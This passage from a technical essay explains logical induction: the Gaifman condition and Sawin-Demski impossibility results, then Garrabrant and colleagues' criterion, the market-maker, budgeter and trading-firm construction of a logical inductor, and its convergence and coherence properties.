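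Mercier and colleagues prove that any assignment that is coherent relative to Peano arithmetic and satisfies the Gaifman condition gives credence 1 to every truth of arithmetic and 0 to every falsehood. If some number has a checkable property, Peano arithmetic proves that one does, so coherence requires credence 1 in "some number has it". If no number has the property, Peano arithmetic refutes each instance, and the Gaifman condition then requires credence 0. Repeating the argument covers sentences with any number of "every"s and "some"s. But Alfred Tarski showed that no formula of arithmetic can define arithmetical truth. The limit of a program's credences is always definable in arithmetic, so no program's credences can converge to this assignment.

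Mercier and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. Gaifman and Marc Snir suggested in 1982 requiring only that the credences be definable for simple empirical sentences, but this leaves out mathematics. Another option is to limit the complexity of the arithmetical sentences, but to make the credences computable, we would have to exclude every sentence that quantifies over all numbers without an upper limit. Mercier and colleagues call this "draconian". Giving up the Gaifman condition brings us back to assignments that a program can approach only in the limit.

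They end by suggesting impossible worlds, perhaps requiring only that a reasoner be certain of *B* given *A* and "if *A*, then *B*". That requirement seems too weak, because anyone who is coherent over the propositionally consistent worlds satisfies it, even if they give "1 + 1 = 2" a probability of 1/2.

### Sawin and Demski's theorem

According to Garrabrant and colleagues, probabilities that a program can approach in the limit cannot be both fully coherent and Gaifman inductive, even if Gaifman inductivity is required only for Π₁ sentences. Will Sawin and Demski showed in 2013 that also weakening coherence leads to a different problem. They found the result at a workshop hosted by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which released their paper in 2014.

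The theorem also concerns Π₂ sentences, which say that for every number *x* there is a number *y* that stands in some checkable relation to it. "The digit 7 occurs infinitely often in π" is an example, since it says that after every position there is a later one with a 7. According to MIRI's *New report* (2014), the theorem shows that a rational agent that becomes certain of true Π₁ sentences and satisfies some plausible coherence conditions must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π₂ sentences. The paper's title restricts this result to computable probability distributions that converge.

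A sentence about the program's own credences shows how this can happen. Gödel's methods allow us to write a sentence *Z* that says:

*For every number k, there is a day after day k on which the program's credence in Z is below 1/k.*

Suppose *Z* is false. Then for some particular *k*, the credence in *Z* is at least 1/*k* on every day after day *k*. This statement about *k* is a true Π₁ sentence, so the program's credence in it tends to 1. Since it implies "not *Z*", the credence in "not *Z*" also tends to 1, and the credence in *Z* tends to 0. But then the credence in *Z* falls below 1/*k* on some day after day *k*, which is a contradiction.

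So *Z* is true, and the credence in it gets arbitrarily close to 0. Since the credence converges, the program assigns *Z* a limiting credence of 0, although no sound theory could refute *Z*. The only coherence conditions the argument uses are that the limiting credences in a sentence and its negation add up to 1, and that a sentence never has a higher limiting credence than any sentence it provably implies.

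So no program can have limiting credences that are non-dogmatic, Gaifman inductive, and coherent even in this weak sense. Gaifman inductivity seems the best of the three to give up, because a reasoner whose credence in *C* stays at 0.7 is too cautious but has not ruled out the truth. Garrabrant and colleagues also give it up in *Logical Induction*.

### Waiting for a proof

One simple rule gives every sentence credence 0 until a proof of it appears, and credence 1 from then on. A computer can follow this rule by searching through all possible proofs. Its credence in every provable sentence eventually becomes 1, and its credence in every refutable sentence is 0 from the start.

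The rule is not quite coherent in the limit, because *C* and "not *C*" both stay at 0 forever. To fix this, the program can follow the rule for the first 10*ᴸ* days for a sentence with *L* symbols and then switch to Demski's procedure, which gives it the same limits as Demski's. But this doesn't make the program any more useful, because on any given day it is still just waiting for proofs of all but the shortest sentences.

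The waiting rule gives credence 0 to each of the ten possible values of the quadrillionth digit of π until someone calculates it. A bookie can therefore get all ten tickets for nothing and collect a dollar when someone calculates the digit. He can then do the same with each later digit. The rule is eventually right about every digit, but anyone who bets by it loses a dollar on each one.

Demski's approach requires the credences on day *n* to be 1 for every theorem with a proof of length *n* or less. Garrabrant and colleagues point out in *Inductive Coherence* that this puts no limit on the credence in a theorem before the program finds the proof. A useful criterion must also reward being right early. They propose one based on the credence on day *n* in the *n*th sentence of a sequence that a program can write down quickly.

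For example, ten sentences can each give a different value for the digit of π at position 10*ⁿ*. They are easy to write down, and exactly one is clearly true, but calculating the digit soon takes far too long. Inductive coherence requires the sum of the ten credences on day *n* to tend to 1 as *n* grows, whereas the waiting rule's sum stays at 0. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a version of Demski's procedure meets this requirement. The procedure draws random programs that print lists of sentences, so it can accept an endless pattern in a single draw.

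But Ann's credences, with 0.91 in a 7 at every place, also add up to 1. Garrabrant and colleagues think that a reasonable estimator that can't calculate the digit should give a 7 a probability of 0.1, but they see no reason to expect this of every inductively coherent procedure.

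## The logical induction criterion

Nothing so far stops Ann from giving a 7 a credence of 0.91 at every decimal place of π, but anyone could win money from her without calculating any digits. They would sell her a ticket for 91 cents that pays $1 if a given digit is 7, wait for somebody to work out the digit, and then do the same at a later place. If about a tenth of the digits are 7s, they gain 91 cents nine times out of ten and lose 9 cents otherwise. They would make an average of 81 cents a ticket, with no limit on how many they could sell.

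Under the logical induction criterion, credences are unreasonable if they allow this kind of endless profit. Garrabrant, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, Andrew Critch, Nate Soares and Jessica Taylor proposed it in 2016. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2016), the group already had simple algorithms that learned logical relationships, such as two answers excluding each other, and others that learned statistical patterns, such as how often each digit of π appears. To the group's surprise, the two kinds of algorithm seemed incompatible, and Garrabrant arrived at the criterion while trying to combine their abilities.

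AI researchers wanted such a theory because a machine that reasons about programs, or about itself, can't work out everything that follows from the information it has. They also expected that comparing practical shortcuts with a method known to work in principle would help them build more reliable machines. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, gives the example of an AI agent that encounters an unfamiliar program and needs some degree of confidence in what the program will do before a proof is available.

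### Markets and deductive processes

A market is a program that takes a day *n* and a sentence *A* and returns a fraction P*ₙ*(*A*) from 0 to 1. We can think of this number as both Ann's credence in *A* on day *n* and the price in dollars at which she must buy or sell tickets on *A* that day. The prices don't have to be coherent, and there is no limit on how long the program takes to calculate them.

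Garrabrant and colleagues picture someone recording her credences in a huge spreadsheet, with a row for each sentence and a column for each day. She writes them down because the theory must distinguish what she has already concluded from what she could conclude by thinking longer. For example, most people know at once that 1 + 1 is even, but they have to count the ones in a long sum of ones to tell whether it is even.

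A deductive process is a computable procedure that produces a finite list *Dₙ* of proved sentences on each day *n*, keeping every sentence from earlier lists. In the standard example, *Dₙ* contains the theorems of Peano arithmetic that have a proof of at most *n* characters. A community of mathematicians who submit computer-checked proofs to a shared database would be another example. The definitions use only the proved sentences, not their proofs.

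The worlds that count on day *n* are the propositionally consistent worlds in which every sentence in *Dₙ* is true. Garrabrant and colleagues write this set as PC(*Dₙ*). If the list contains *A* and "if *A*, then *B*", then *B* is true in every remaining world, even if *B* isn't on the list. But until the list settles whether the quadrillionth digit of π is a 7, it is a 7 in some of the remaining worlds and not in others. A process that lists the theorems of Peano arithmetic eventually rules out all the worlds inconsistent with the theory, and only those.

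### Trading strategies and traders

A trading strategy for day *n* is a rule that turns the prices on all days up to and including day *n* into an order. The order lists how many tickets to buy on each of finitely many sentences. The number can be a fraction, and a negative number means selling. For example, an order for 3 tickets on *A* and −2 tickets on *B*, at prices of 40 and 30 cents, costs 3 × 40 − 2 × 30 = 60 cents.

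A strategy can make money without predicting whether a sentence is true. In one of the paper's examples, a strategy compares the price of *A* with the price of "not not *A*", which has the same truth value in every propositionally consistent world. If the prices are 40 and 60 cents, the difference is 0.2 dollars, so the strategy buys 0.2 of a ticket on *A* for 8 cents and sells 0.2 of a ticket on "not not *A*" for 12 cents. The payoffs cancel out in every such world, leaving a profit of 4 cents. If the prices were closer, the order would be smaller. Every strategy's orders must vary continuously with the prices, because if a strategy switched abruptly from buying to selling, there might be no price Ann could set at which it would stop trading.

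A trader is a sequence of trading strategies, one for each day. The criterion applies only to efficiently computable traders, meaning that some program can write out the trader's strategy for day *n* in time polynomial in *n*.

This time limit doesn't apply to Ann, who can spend much more time on calculation than any of the traders. This is possible because a strategy is a formula with gaps for the prices, so a trader can write it quickly even if the prices take far longer to calculate.

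### Net worth and exploitation

Write *Tᵢ*(*A*) for the number of tickets on *A* that a trader buys on day *i*, given the actual prices. Let *W*(*A*) be 1 if *A* is true in the world *W* and 0 if it is false. At the end of day *n*, the trader's net worth in *W* is

*Nₙ*(*W*) = Σ *Tᵢ*(*A*) × (*W*(*A*) − P*ᵢ*(*A*)),

where the sum covers every day *i* from 1 to *n* and every sentence *A*. Each ticket contributes what it pays in *W* minus what it cost. On any single day this is the expression *S*·(*w* − *c*) from the proof of the Dutch book theorem, except that the trader is now the one placing the order and Ann is on the other side.

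After the order for 3 tickets on *A* and −2 on *B*, which cost 60 cents, the trader has these net worths:

| World | What the tickets are worth | Net worth |
|---|---|---|
| Both true | $1.00 | +$0.40 |
| Only *A* true | $3.00 | +$2.40 |
| Only *B* true | −$2.00 | −$2.60 |
| Neither true | $0.00 | −$0.60 |

If the deductive process then lists "if *B*, then *A*", the third row no longer counts. The trader's worst possible position improves from −$2.60 to −$0.60, although the process has listed neither *A* nor *B* and the trader has made no new trades.

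A trader exploits the market, relative to a deductive process, if the set

{ *Nₙ*(*W*) : *n* = 1, 2, 3, … and *W* ∈ PC(*Dₙ*) }

is bounded below but not bounded above. To read this in words, imagine writing down the trader's net worth at the end of every day, once for each world that the process has not excluded by then. The numbers are bounded below if there is some amount, perhaps minus a hundred dollars or minus a billion, that none of them ever falls beneath. They are not bounded above if, whatever amount we name, at least one of them exceeds it.

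A market satisfies the logical induction criterion if no efficiently computable trader exploits it. Garrabrant and colleagues call such a market a logical inductor and prove that one exists for every deductive process.

### Two traders who exploit a market

In the paper's first example, a market prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents every day, and a trader buys one ticket on it each day. Suppose the deductive process lists the sentence on day 100.

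| End of day | Money spent | Net worth where the sentence is false | Net worth where it is true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $0.50 | −$0.50 | +$0.50 |
| 99 | $49.50 | −$49.50 | +$49.50 |
| 100 | $50.00 | no such world remains | +$50.00 |
| 1,000 | $500.00 | no such world remains | +$500.00 |

The trader's net worth never falls below −$49.50 in any world consistent with the sentences proved so far, and from day 100 it rises by 50 cents a day forever, so the trader exploits the market. This would be true however late the proof arrived, because the amount at risk stops growing once the sentence is proved.

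Garrabrant and colleagues describe Ann as paying out a dollar on each ticket when the deductive process confirms the sentence, but their second example shows that this picture is incomplete. Suppose Peano arithmetic proves "*A* or *B*" but proves neither *A* nor *B*. Ann charges 20 cents for a ticket on *A* and 30 cents for a ticket on *B*. A trader buys ten of each for $2 + $3 = $5.

Neither sentence will ever appear on the list, so no ticket pays out. But once the list contains "*A* or *B*", at least one of the two is true in every remaining world. The twenty tickets are then worth at least $10, and $20 in worlds where both sentences are true, so the trader is at least $5 ahead. If Ann keeps her prices and the trader repeats the order every day, its net worth grows without limit in all of those worlds. Its possible loss is at most $5 for each day before the process listed "*A* or *B*".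 This is an ordinary Dutch book, repeated daily, against someone whose credences in *A* and *B* add up to less than 1. Incoherent prices can therefore violate the criterion even for sentences that nobody will ever settle.

### Gains that are only possible

In both examples, the trader has eventually made money in every remaining world. The definition requires only that the trader's net worth rise without limit in *some* of the worlds that count and not fall without limit in others.

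The waiting rule, for instance, always gives credence 0 to *C*, the independent sentence "Peano arithmetic is consistent". A trader can therefore get a free ticket on *C* every day. After *n* days, its tickets are worth *n* dollars in the worlds where *C* is true and nothing in the rest, and worlds of both kinds always remain. The trader risks nothing and its possible gains have no limit, so it exploits the waiting rule.

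This makes the criterion stricter than coherence in one respect. Anyone who keeps their credence in *C* at 0 forever fails it, even though a credence of 0 can be coherent, just as Ann could coherently be certain of rain when snow was possible.

### Comparison with the classical criterion

Garrabrant and colleagues present their criterion as a weakening of the ban on Dutch books. It differs from the classical version for arithmetic in four ways:

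| | Classical criterion | Logical induction criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Who may bet | Any bookie, however much calculation the bets require | Any trader that can write its orders in polynomial time |
| Over which worlds | All worlds consistent with the theory | On day *n*, the worlds propositionally consistent with the sentences proved by then |
| How many bets | One finite set, at one set of prices | A finite order every day, without end, at each day's prices |
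| What counts as failure | A loss for the agent in every world | A trader whose possible net worth is bounded below but not above |

To see what each change does, let *D* be the sentence that the quadrillionth digit of π is a 7. Suppose that Ann's credence in *D* is 0.1 and that the digit is in fact a 7, though nobody has calculated it.

Selling a ticket on *D* for 10 cents loses money in every world consistent with arithmetic, but not in every world that counts today, because in some of those the digit is not a 7. This is close to Pettigrew's proposal to use the worlds a person has not ruled out. Here, though, the published list rules out worlds, so Ann can't escape criticism by failing to notice what is on it.

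Once the worlds are changed, the argument no longer requires omniscience, but it requires very little else, as Ann's credences of 0.91 show. Repeated betting restores some of the argument's force. Suppose that on each day *n* Ann prices a ticket on "the digit at position 10*ⁿ* is a 7", so that *D* is the claim for day 15. A trader can sell her a ticket for 91 cents, wait until the deductive process settles that digit, then sell her a ticket on the current day's digit, and so on. It exploits her unless nearly all the digits it bets on are 7s. Yuan (2016), in *Logical Uncertainty and Logical Induction*, gives the same intuition for why a logical inductor's credence in such claims must eventually be about 1/10.

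But if a bookie with unlimited computing time could bet day after day, Ann would again have to be omniscient to avoid exploitation. He could calculate each digit before she priced it. If her credence in every digit was 0.1, he would buy the winning ticket for 10 cents, hold it until the deductive process confirmed the result, collect his dollar and move on to a later digit. He would never have more than 10 cents at risk, and he would gain 90 cents each time. Ann could stop him only by knowing the digits in advance. Limiting traders to polynomial time protects her, because known methods take at least about 10*ⁿ* steps to calculate the digit at position 10*ⁿ*, which grows faster than any polynomial in *n*.

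### Why profits must be unlimited

Limiting the traders' time is not enough to protect Ann's credence in *D*, because a trader doesn't have to calculate a digit to be right about it. Ten very short programs could each always buy tickets on a different value for the quadrillionth digit, from 0 to 9. All ten would run quickly, and one would certainly be buying the right ticket. If winning a single bet counted as exploitation, Ann would have to be certain of the right answer from the first day.

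The criterion avoids this by not counting a finite gain as exploitation. Suppose the lucky program buys one ticket a day for 10 cents until the deductive process settles the digit on day 1,000, and Ann raises her price to a dollar the next morning. The program has spent $100 on tickets worth $1,000, but it can gain nothing more from *D*, so it has not exploited her despite its $900 profit. If she had kept the price at 10 cents forever, the program would have exploited her.

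A longer program could win a trillion bets by storing the first trillion digits of π, but no program can store infinitely many answers, so a trader that keeps winning must have a general method for finding bets that Ann has mispriced. It must also be able to carry out that method in polynomial time. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore expect a market that meets the criterion to learn every pattern that such a method could detect.

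Because the criterion ignores finite gains, Ann doesn't have to know every tautology either. Suppose she gives a very long tautology a credence of 0.9. A trader that buys a $1 ticket on it for 90 cents is certain to gain 10 cents, even before the deductive process has listed anything. Ann still meets the criterion if she eventually corrects the price and such mistakes don't give any trader unlimited profits.

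### Why losses must be limited

The definition of exploitation must also require that a trader's possible losses be limited. If unlimited possible gains were enough, every market would be exploitable. Suppose Ann always charges 70 cents for a ticket on *C*. A trader that buys one every day gains 30 cents a day in the worlds where *C* is true, and a trader that sells one every day gains 70 cents a day in the worlds where *C* is false. Neither kind of world is ever ruled out, so both traders would count as exploiting her. Changing the price wouldn't help, because the buyer's possible gains are unlimited at any price below a dollar, and the seller's are unlimited at a dollar.

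Under the full definition, neither trader exploits her, because neither has a limit on its losses. After *n* days, the buyer could have lost 70*n* cents and the seller 30*n* cents.

Limiting the losses also rules out the old gambling system of doubling the bet after each loss. Ann charges 50 cents for a ticket on "the digit at position 10ⁿ is even". A trader buys one ticket and waits for the result. If the ticket loses, the trader buys two on a later digit, then four, then eight, until a bet wins. Three losses cost 50 cents, $1 and $2. If the eight tickets then win, the trader gains $4 and finishes 50 cents ahead. It can then start again with one ticket, and every completed round adds another 50 cents.

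If the digits behave like coin tosses, this trader's winnings have no upper limit, even though no price could be fairer than Ann's. But 20 losses in a row would leave it $524,287.50 behind on that round, and if it plays long enough it will have losing runs of every length. Its net worth therefore has no lower bound, so it doesn't count as exploiting her. MIRI calls this restriction "finite risk tolerance". In Yuan's version, a bookie can't make arbitrarily large amounts of money from a logical inductor unless it is willing to take arbitrarily large risks.

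The limit applies to the trader's whole history, not to each order. A trader may place larger and larger orders, or hold more and more unsettled tickets, as long as its earlier profits cover any possible loss beyond some fixed amount. That amount can be any size, so a trader that puts a trillion dollars at risk before it starts to win counts just as much as one that risks 10 cents.

### What one day's prices can show

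Because the criterion allows finite gains, it does not constrain the prices on any particular day. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting every price on day 23 to 0. A trader could take a great deal of money from Ann on day 23, but its profits can grow without limit only if it finds new mistakes on later days.

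The classical criterion can rule out a single set of credences, such as 0.6 in both *A* and "not *A*", but the logical induction criterion applies only to an infinite sequence of such sets. If Ann publishes her prices for a million days, nobody can tell from those prices alone whether she meets the new criterion, because that depends on her later prices. The criterion also doesn't determine what she should charge for a ticket on *D* on day 15.

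## How to compute prices that no efficient trader exploits

No finite record of Ann's prices can show that she meets the criterion, so she needs a method of setting prices that is certain to meet it in the long run. Garrabrant and colleagues found one. It works because a trading strategy is a formula, which Ann can read before she sets the prices that go into it.

### One trader and one ticket

Suppose there is only one trader, and it trades only tickets on *A*. At a price of *x* dollars, it buys 6 − 10*x* tickets, so it buys five at 10 cents and sells four at a dollar. Ann should set the price at 60 cents, because the trader then makes no trade and gains nothing whether or not *A* is true.

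A second trader buys three tickets whatever they cost. Ann can't stop it by raising the price, but if she charges $1 per ticket, it pays $3 for tickets that return at most $3, so it can't profit. If a trader always sells, Ann should set the price at $0.

One of these answers exists whenever the size of the order varies continuously with the price, because a trader that buys at some prices and sells at others must do neither at some price in between. In *Defensive Forecasting* (2005), Vovk, Takemura and Shafer proved this for forecasts of one event at a time. *In Defense of Defensive Forecasting* (Perdomo and Recht, 2025) explains how to find the price quickly. Ann first checks whether $0 or $1 works. If neither does, the trader buys at $0 and sells at $1, and she can keep halving the interval between a price where it buys and a price where it sells. Ten halvings narrow the interval to about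 a tenth of a cent.

How good these prices are depends on which trader they are computed to defeat. Suppose Ann prices tickets on a series of coin tosses, and the trader buys when heads have so far come up more often than her prices implied and sells when less often. Perdomo and Recht show that her price for heads will then be $1 after heads and $0 after tails. After *T* tosses, her average price differs from the frequency of heads by at most 1/*T*, yet she is certain about every toss and wrong about half of them.

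Vovk and colleagues tried a trader that instead checks how past tosses turned out when the price was close to the current one. On 1,000 simulated fair tosses, the prices that kept this trader from profiting were nearly the same as an ordinary estimate based on the frequency of heads so far.

### A trader that defeats every price

Let *Q* be the sentence "the price of *Q* today is below 50 cents". A trader buys one ticket on *Q* if the price is below 50 cents and sells one otherwise.

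| Price of *Q* | *Q* is | The trader | Its gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 cents | true | buys | 60 cents |
| 50 cents | false | sells | 50 cents |
| 90 cents | false | sells | 90 cents |

The trader can use a new sentence of this kind for each bet, and wait for the deductive process to settle one bet before it makes the next. It never risks more than 50 cents, and it gains at least 50 cents on each bet. If the rules allowed this trader, no market could meet the criterion.

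The rules exclude this trader because its order jumps from buying to selling at 50 cents. A continuous trader can come close to the same strategy by buying 50 − 100*x* tickets, where *x* is the price in dollars, up to a limit of one ticket bought or sold. It buys one ticket at 49 cents or less and sells one at 51 cents or more. Ann can safely charge 50 cents, because although *Q* is false at that price, the trader makes no bet on it.

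Garrabrant and colleagues describe the continuity condition as giving traders only finite precision, since a small enough change in price barely affects their trades. They enforce the condition by restricting the formulas a strategy may use. A strategy can combine prices and fractions by adding, multiplying and taking the larger of two numbers. It can also divide, but the formula replaces any divisor below 1 with 1, so it never divides by zero.

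The statistician Philip Dawid had used a similar example to show that no forecasting method can be well calibrated if an event happens exactly when its forecast probability is below 0.5. Vovk and colleagues reply that continuous tests cannot detect this failure. They say a forecaster apparently has to choose her forecasts partly at random to pass tests that distinguish sharply between forecasts of 0.5 and forecasts just below it.

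### Many sentences at once

A trader's order for one ticket can depend on the prices of other tickets, so Ann can't set each price separately. If the trader's strategy involves *m* sentences, she can treat the list of their prices as a point in an *m*-dimensional cube whose sides run from 0 to 1.

Let *T*(*A*) be the trader's order for tickets on *A* at these prices. Consider a rule that moves every price at once:

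new price of *A* = P(*A*) + *T*(*A*), or the nearer of 0 and 1 if the sum falls outside that range.

Adding a number of tickets to a price makes no economic sense, as Garrabrant and colleagues more or less admit, but it works. The rule is continuous because the orders are, and it takes every point of the cube to a point of the cube, so by Brouwer's fixed-point theorem it leaves at least one point unchanged.

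At a point that doesn't move, each sentence satisfies one of three conditions:

- the trader doesn't trade tickets on it
- the trader buys them and the price is already a dollar
- the trader sells them and the price is already 0.

In every case, *T*(*A*) × (*W*(*A*) − P(*A*)) is zero or negative in every world *W*. The trader's profit for the day is the sum of these terms, so the trader can't profit in any world.

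The theorem shows that such prices exist, but applying the rule repeatedly may not lead to them. One example is the strategy that bought 0.2 of a ticket on *A* at 40 cents and sold 0.2 of a ticket on "not not *A*" at 60 cents. The rule raises the price of *A* to 60 cents and lowers the price of "not not *A*" to 40. Applying it again reverses the change, so the prices would keep swapping forever, even though the rule would leave any pair of equal prices unchanged.

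The argument protects Ann in every assignment of true and false to the sentences, including the inconsistent ones, so it doesn't depend on logical relations between the sentences. *Defensive forecasting for linear protocols* gives a more general theorem, in which the forecast lies in the closed convex hull of the possible outcomes. If every assignment is possible, the hull is the whole cube.

### The market maker

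The prices that Brouwer's theorem guarantees may be irrational numbers. For example, a trader that buys 1 − 2*x*² tickets at price *x* stops trading only when *x* is 1/√2, or about 0.7071. Ann's prices have to be rational numbers, so she can only approximate this price.

The first part of the algorithm, called the market maker, goes through all possible lists of fractions one by one. On day *n* it stops at the first list of prices that limits the trader's profit for that day to at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars in every world. For the trader above, a price of 70 cents allows a profit of 0.6 cents if the sentence is true. This is within the limit on day 7 (about 0.8 cents) but not on day 8 (about 0.4 cents).

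The search always ends. The trader's largest possible profit varies continuously with the prices and is at most zero at the fixed point, so it is below 2⁻ⁿ at all prices close enough to that point. Some of those prices are fractions. Checking each list takes finitely many steps, because only the sentences in the order matter and they have finitely many combinations of truth values.

The trader's total profit over all days is less than 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + ⋯ = 1 dollar in every world, so the trader never exploits the market.

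### The budgeter

Ann has to defeat every polynomial-time trader, but the market maker can handle only one. She can't just add all their orders together and treat the sum as the order of a single trader, because orders can cancel. If one trader makes unlimited profits by buying a ticket every day, and another sells the same ticket every day, the combined trader makes no profit and Ann never notices the first one.

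The second part of the algorithm, the budgeter, prevents this by limiting each trader's losses to a budget of *b* dollars. Every day it checks whether the trader's net worth was −*b* or below on any earlier day, in any world that the deductive process had left open on that day. If so, the budgeter cancels all the trader's further orders. Otherwise it shrinks today's order, if necessary, so that the trader can't exceed its budget in any world that is still open.

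Suppose the budget is $10 and the trader is $6 behind in some open world, so it has $4 left there. If today's order would lose $8 in that world, and no other world requires a smaller order, the budgeter halves it. This will be the trader's last order, because the budgeter records losses as if the trader had placed the full order, which puts it $14 behind and over its budget.

The possible loss depends on today's prices, which Ann hasn't set yet, so the budgeter writes the reduction as a formula too. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh (2024), in *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable*, describe a simpler version that cancels any order the trader can't afford. They treat the difference as unimportant, but cancelling orders seems to bring back the jumps that the continuity condition excludes. Suppose a trader with $1 orders two tickets and another trader always sells one. If the market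 cancels unaffordable orders, the two traders together buy one ticket at any price up to 50 cents and sell one at any higher price, so no price rules out a profit for them. If the budgeter shrinks the order instead, the first trader buys 1/*x* tickets when the price, *x* dollars, is above 50 cents, and the two orders offset each other at $1.

A budget of *b* does not change the trades of a trader whose net worth always stays above −*b*. A trader that exploits the market has bounded losses, so it still exploits the market if its budget is large enough.

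### The trading firm

The third part, the trading firm, combines the traders. This requires a list of them, but no general test can tell whether a program runs in polynomial time. The firm therefore pairs every program with every polynomial. On day *n* it runs the program for at most the number of steps the polynomial allows, and it treats the order as zero if the program hasn't produced a valid strategy by then. Each pair is a polynomial-time trader, and the list includes every such trader.

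Trader number *k* starts on day *k*. The firm includes a copy of it for each whole-dollar budget *b* and multiplies that copy's orders by 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. A copy with budget *b* can lose at most *b* dollars before this scaling, so all the copies together can lose the firm at most $2, the sum of *b* × 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ over all *k* and *b*.

The firm can calculate its order even though it has infinitely many members. On day *n* only the first *n* traders have started. Each has infinitely many copies with different budgets, but a budget has no effect if it exceeds the most the trader could have lost. For example, if a trader's orders so far could not have lost more than $3 at any prices, its copies with budgets of $4, $5, $6 and so on all place the same order. Leaving out the factor 2⁻ᵏ, their weights add up to 1/16 + 1/32 + 1/64 + ⋯ = 1/8, so the firm can replace their orders with a single order multiplied by 1/8.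 It can always find such a limit on the losses, because prices stay between 0 and 1 and the strategies use only simple operations.

Every day, the firm writes down its combined strategy and the market maker sets prices against it. Proofs affect the prices only through the budgets. For example, suppose the firm has just two members of equal weight, each with a budget of $5. One buys a ticket on *A* every day and the other sells one. Their orders cancel, so any price works, and we can suppose that Ann charges 50 cents. On day 4 the deductive process lists *A*. The buyer is then ahead in every remaining world, while the seller falls 50 cents further behind each day. After day 10 the seller has lost its $5 and the budgeter stops it. From day 11 the firm only buys, so the market maker has to raise the price to almost a dollar.

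### Why no efficient trader exploits these prices

Suppose some polynomial-time trader did exploit them. It would be number *k* in the firm's list for some *k*.

1. The firm ignores the trader's orders before day *k*. Leaving out finitely many orders changes its net worth by a limited amount, so it still exploits the market.
2. Its losses are limited, so some whole-dollar budget *b* never affects it. The copy with that budget also exploits the market.
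3. The firm's net worth is 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ times that copy's, plus the results of all the other copies, which can't lose more than $2 between them. Since the copy's possible net worth has no upper limit, neither does the firm's, and the firm can never be more than $2 behind. So the firm exploits the market too.
4. But the market maker keeps the firm's total profit below $1 in every world, so the firm doesn't exploit the market.

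This contradiction shows that no polynomial-time trader exploits the prices, which proves that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process.

The same argument limits what each trader can win. If the firm never gains $1 and the other copies never lose more than $2, the copy of trader *k* with budget *b* gains less than 3 × 2ᵏ⁺ᵇ dollars. For trader 10 with a budget of $5, the limit is $98,304. But *k* is the trader's position in a list of all programs, and there can be 2¹⁰⁰ programs that are 100 bits long. Most of them come so late in the list that nobody could write out their limits in full.

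### Running time and speed of convergence

Garrabrant and colleagues chose their definitions to make the proofs clear, and they don't give a running time for the algorithm. The running time depends on the order in which the firm lists traders and the market maker lists fractions, and they don't specify either order. The search for prices alone can be enormous. With 20 sentences priced in whole cents, there are more than 10⁴⁰ combinations to try.

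Better searches exist for related problems. *Fixed Point Computation* (Attias, Dagan and colleagues, 2025) gives a method for finding approximate fixed points of smooth functions on a ball, and shows that it beats exhaustive search when the problem includes slight random disturbances. The method's running time still grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, and the paper also proves an exponential lower bound.

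Logical inductors in general should face a trade-off between the time they spend on each day's prices and the number of days their prices take to settle. Garrabrant and colleagues leave the details as an open problem, but they prove that no amount of computing power can make the speed of convergence predictable. Suppose a program could take any sentence *A* and any margin, such as 0.01, and name a day after which Ann's credence in *A* will always be within that margin of 1 if *A* is provable. We could then find out whether any sentence is provable by running two searches side by side:

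- The first looks for a proof of *A*.
- The second tries smaller and smaller margins, and looks for a day after the named one on which Ann's credence in *A* is still outside the margin.

If *A* is provable, the first search succeeds and the second never does. If *A* isn't provable, the second succeeds, because a logical inductor's credence in an unprovable sentence always has a limit below 1. But no procedure can decide provability for every sentence of a theory like Peano arithmetic, so the program can't exist. If Ann's credence in some sentence has been close to 0.7 for a million days, there is no general way to calculate how much longer she must wait before concluding that it has no proof.

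## What follows from being unexploitable

Garrabrant and colleagues use the logical induction criterion to derive rules about the probability axioms, the frequency of digits and what a reasoner should think about herself, though the criterion itself contains no such rules. To derive a rule, they imagine that Ann breaks it over and over. If some efficient trader would then exploit her, she can't keep breaking the rule and still meet the criterion.

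Some of the resulting theorems concern the limit of Ann's credence in one fixed sentence. Others concern her credence on day *n* in the *n*th sentence of an infinite list. The list must be efficiently computable, but settling whether its sentences are true may take far longer than writing them out. From here on, Ann is a logical inductor for Peano arithmetic, which we assume to be consistent.

### Prices that settle and fit together

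Ann's credence in any fixed sentence *A* approaches a limit. If her price for a ticket on *A* instead kept falling below 40 cents and rising above 60, a trader could buy at the low price, sell at the high one and gain at least 20 cents each time, whether or not *A* is true.

The real trader's orders must vary continuously with the price, so it starts buying when the price falls to 45 cents and holds a whole ticket by 40. It starts selling when the price rises to 55 cents and has nothing left by 60. This still earns it at least 10 cents a cycle. It must also limit its possible losses, so it never holds more than one ticket or risks more than 45 cents.

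The limits are also coherent over the worlds consistent with Peano arithmetic. The first probability axiom holds automatically, because prices are never negative. Three traders enforce the rest:

| Rule for the limits | Prices that break it | The trader's order each day |
|---|---|---|
| A theorem has credence 1 | 0.9 for a theorem | Buy one ticket on it |
| A refutable sentence has credence 0 | 0.1 for a refutable sentence | Sell one ticket on it |
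| Credences in exclusive sentences add up | 0.5 for *A*, 0.3 for *B*, 0.7 for "*A* or *B*" | Sell one ticket on *A* and one on *B*, and buy one on "*A* or *B*" |

If Ann's prices settle near the ones in the table, each trader gains about 10 cents a day forever. Each starts trading only when her prices are close to their limits and the deductive process has proved the facts the trade relies on, for instance that *A* and *B* exclude each other. A late enough starting day can simply be written into the trader's program, because the criterion covers every trader that runs in polynomial time. The third trader profits even if Peano arithmetic can't prove or disprove either *A* or *B*, because the payoffs of its tickets cancel out in every remaining world.

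Demski's procedure has coherent limits too. What distinguishes a logical inductor is how it behaves while it is still waiting for proofs.

### Learning ahead of proof

If Peano arithmetic proves every sentence on an efficiently computable list, Ann's credence on day *n* in the *n*th sentence tends to 1. If it refutes them all, her credence tends to 0. Garrabrant and colleagues call this theorem provability induction.

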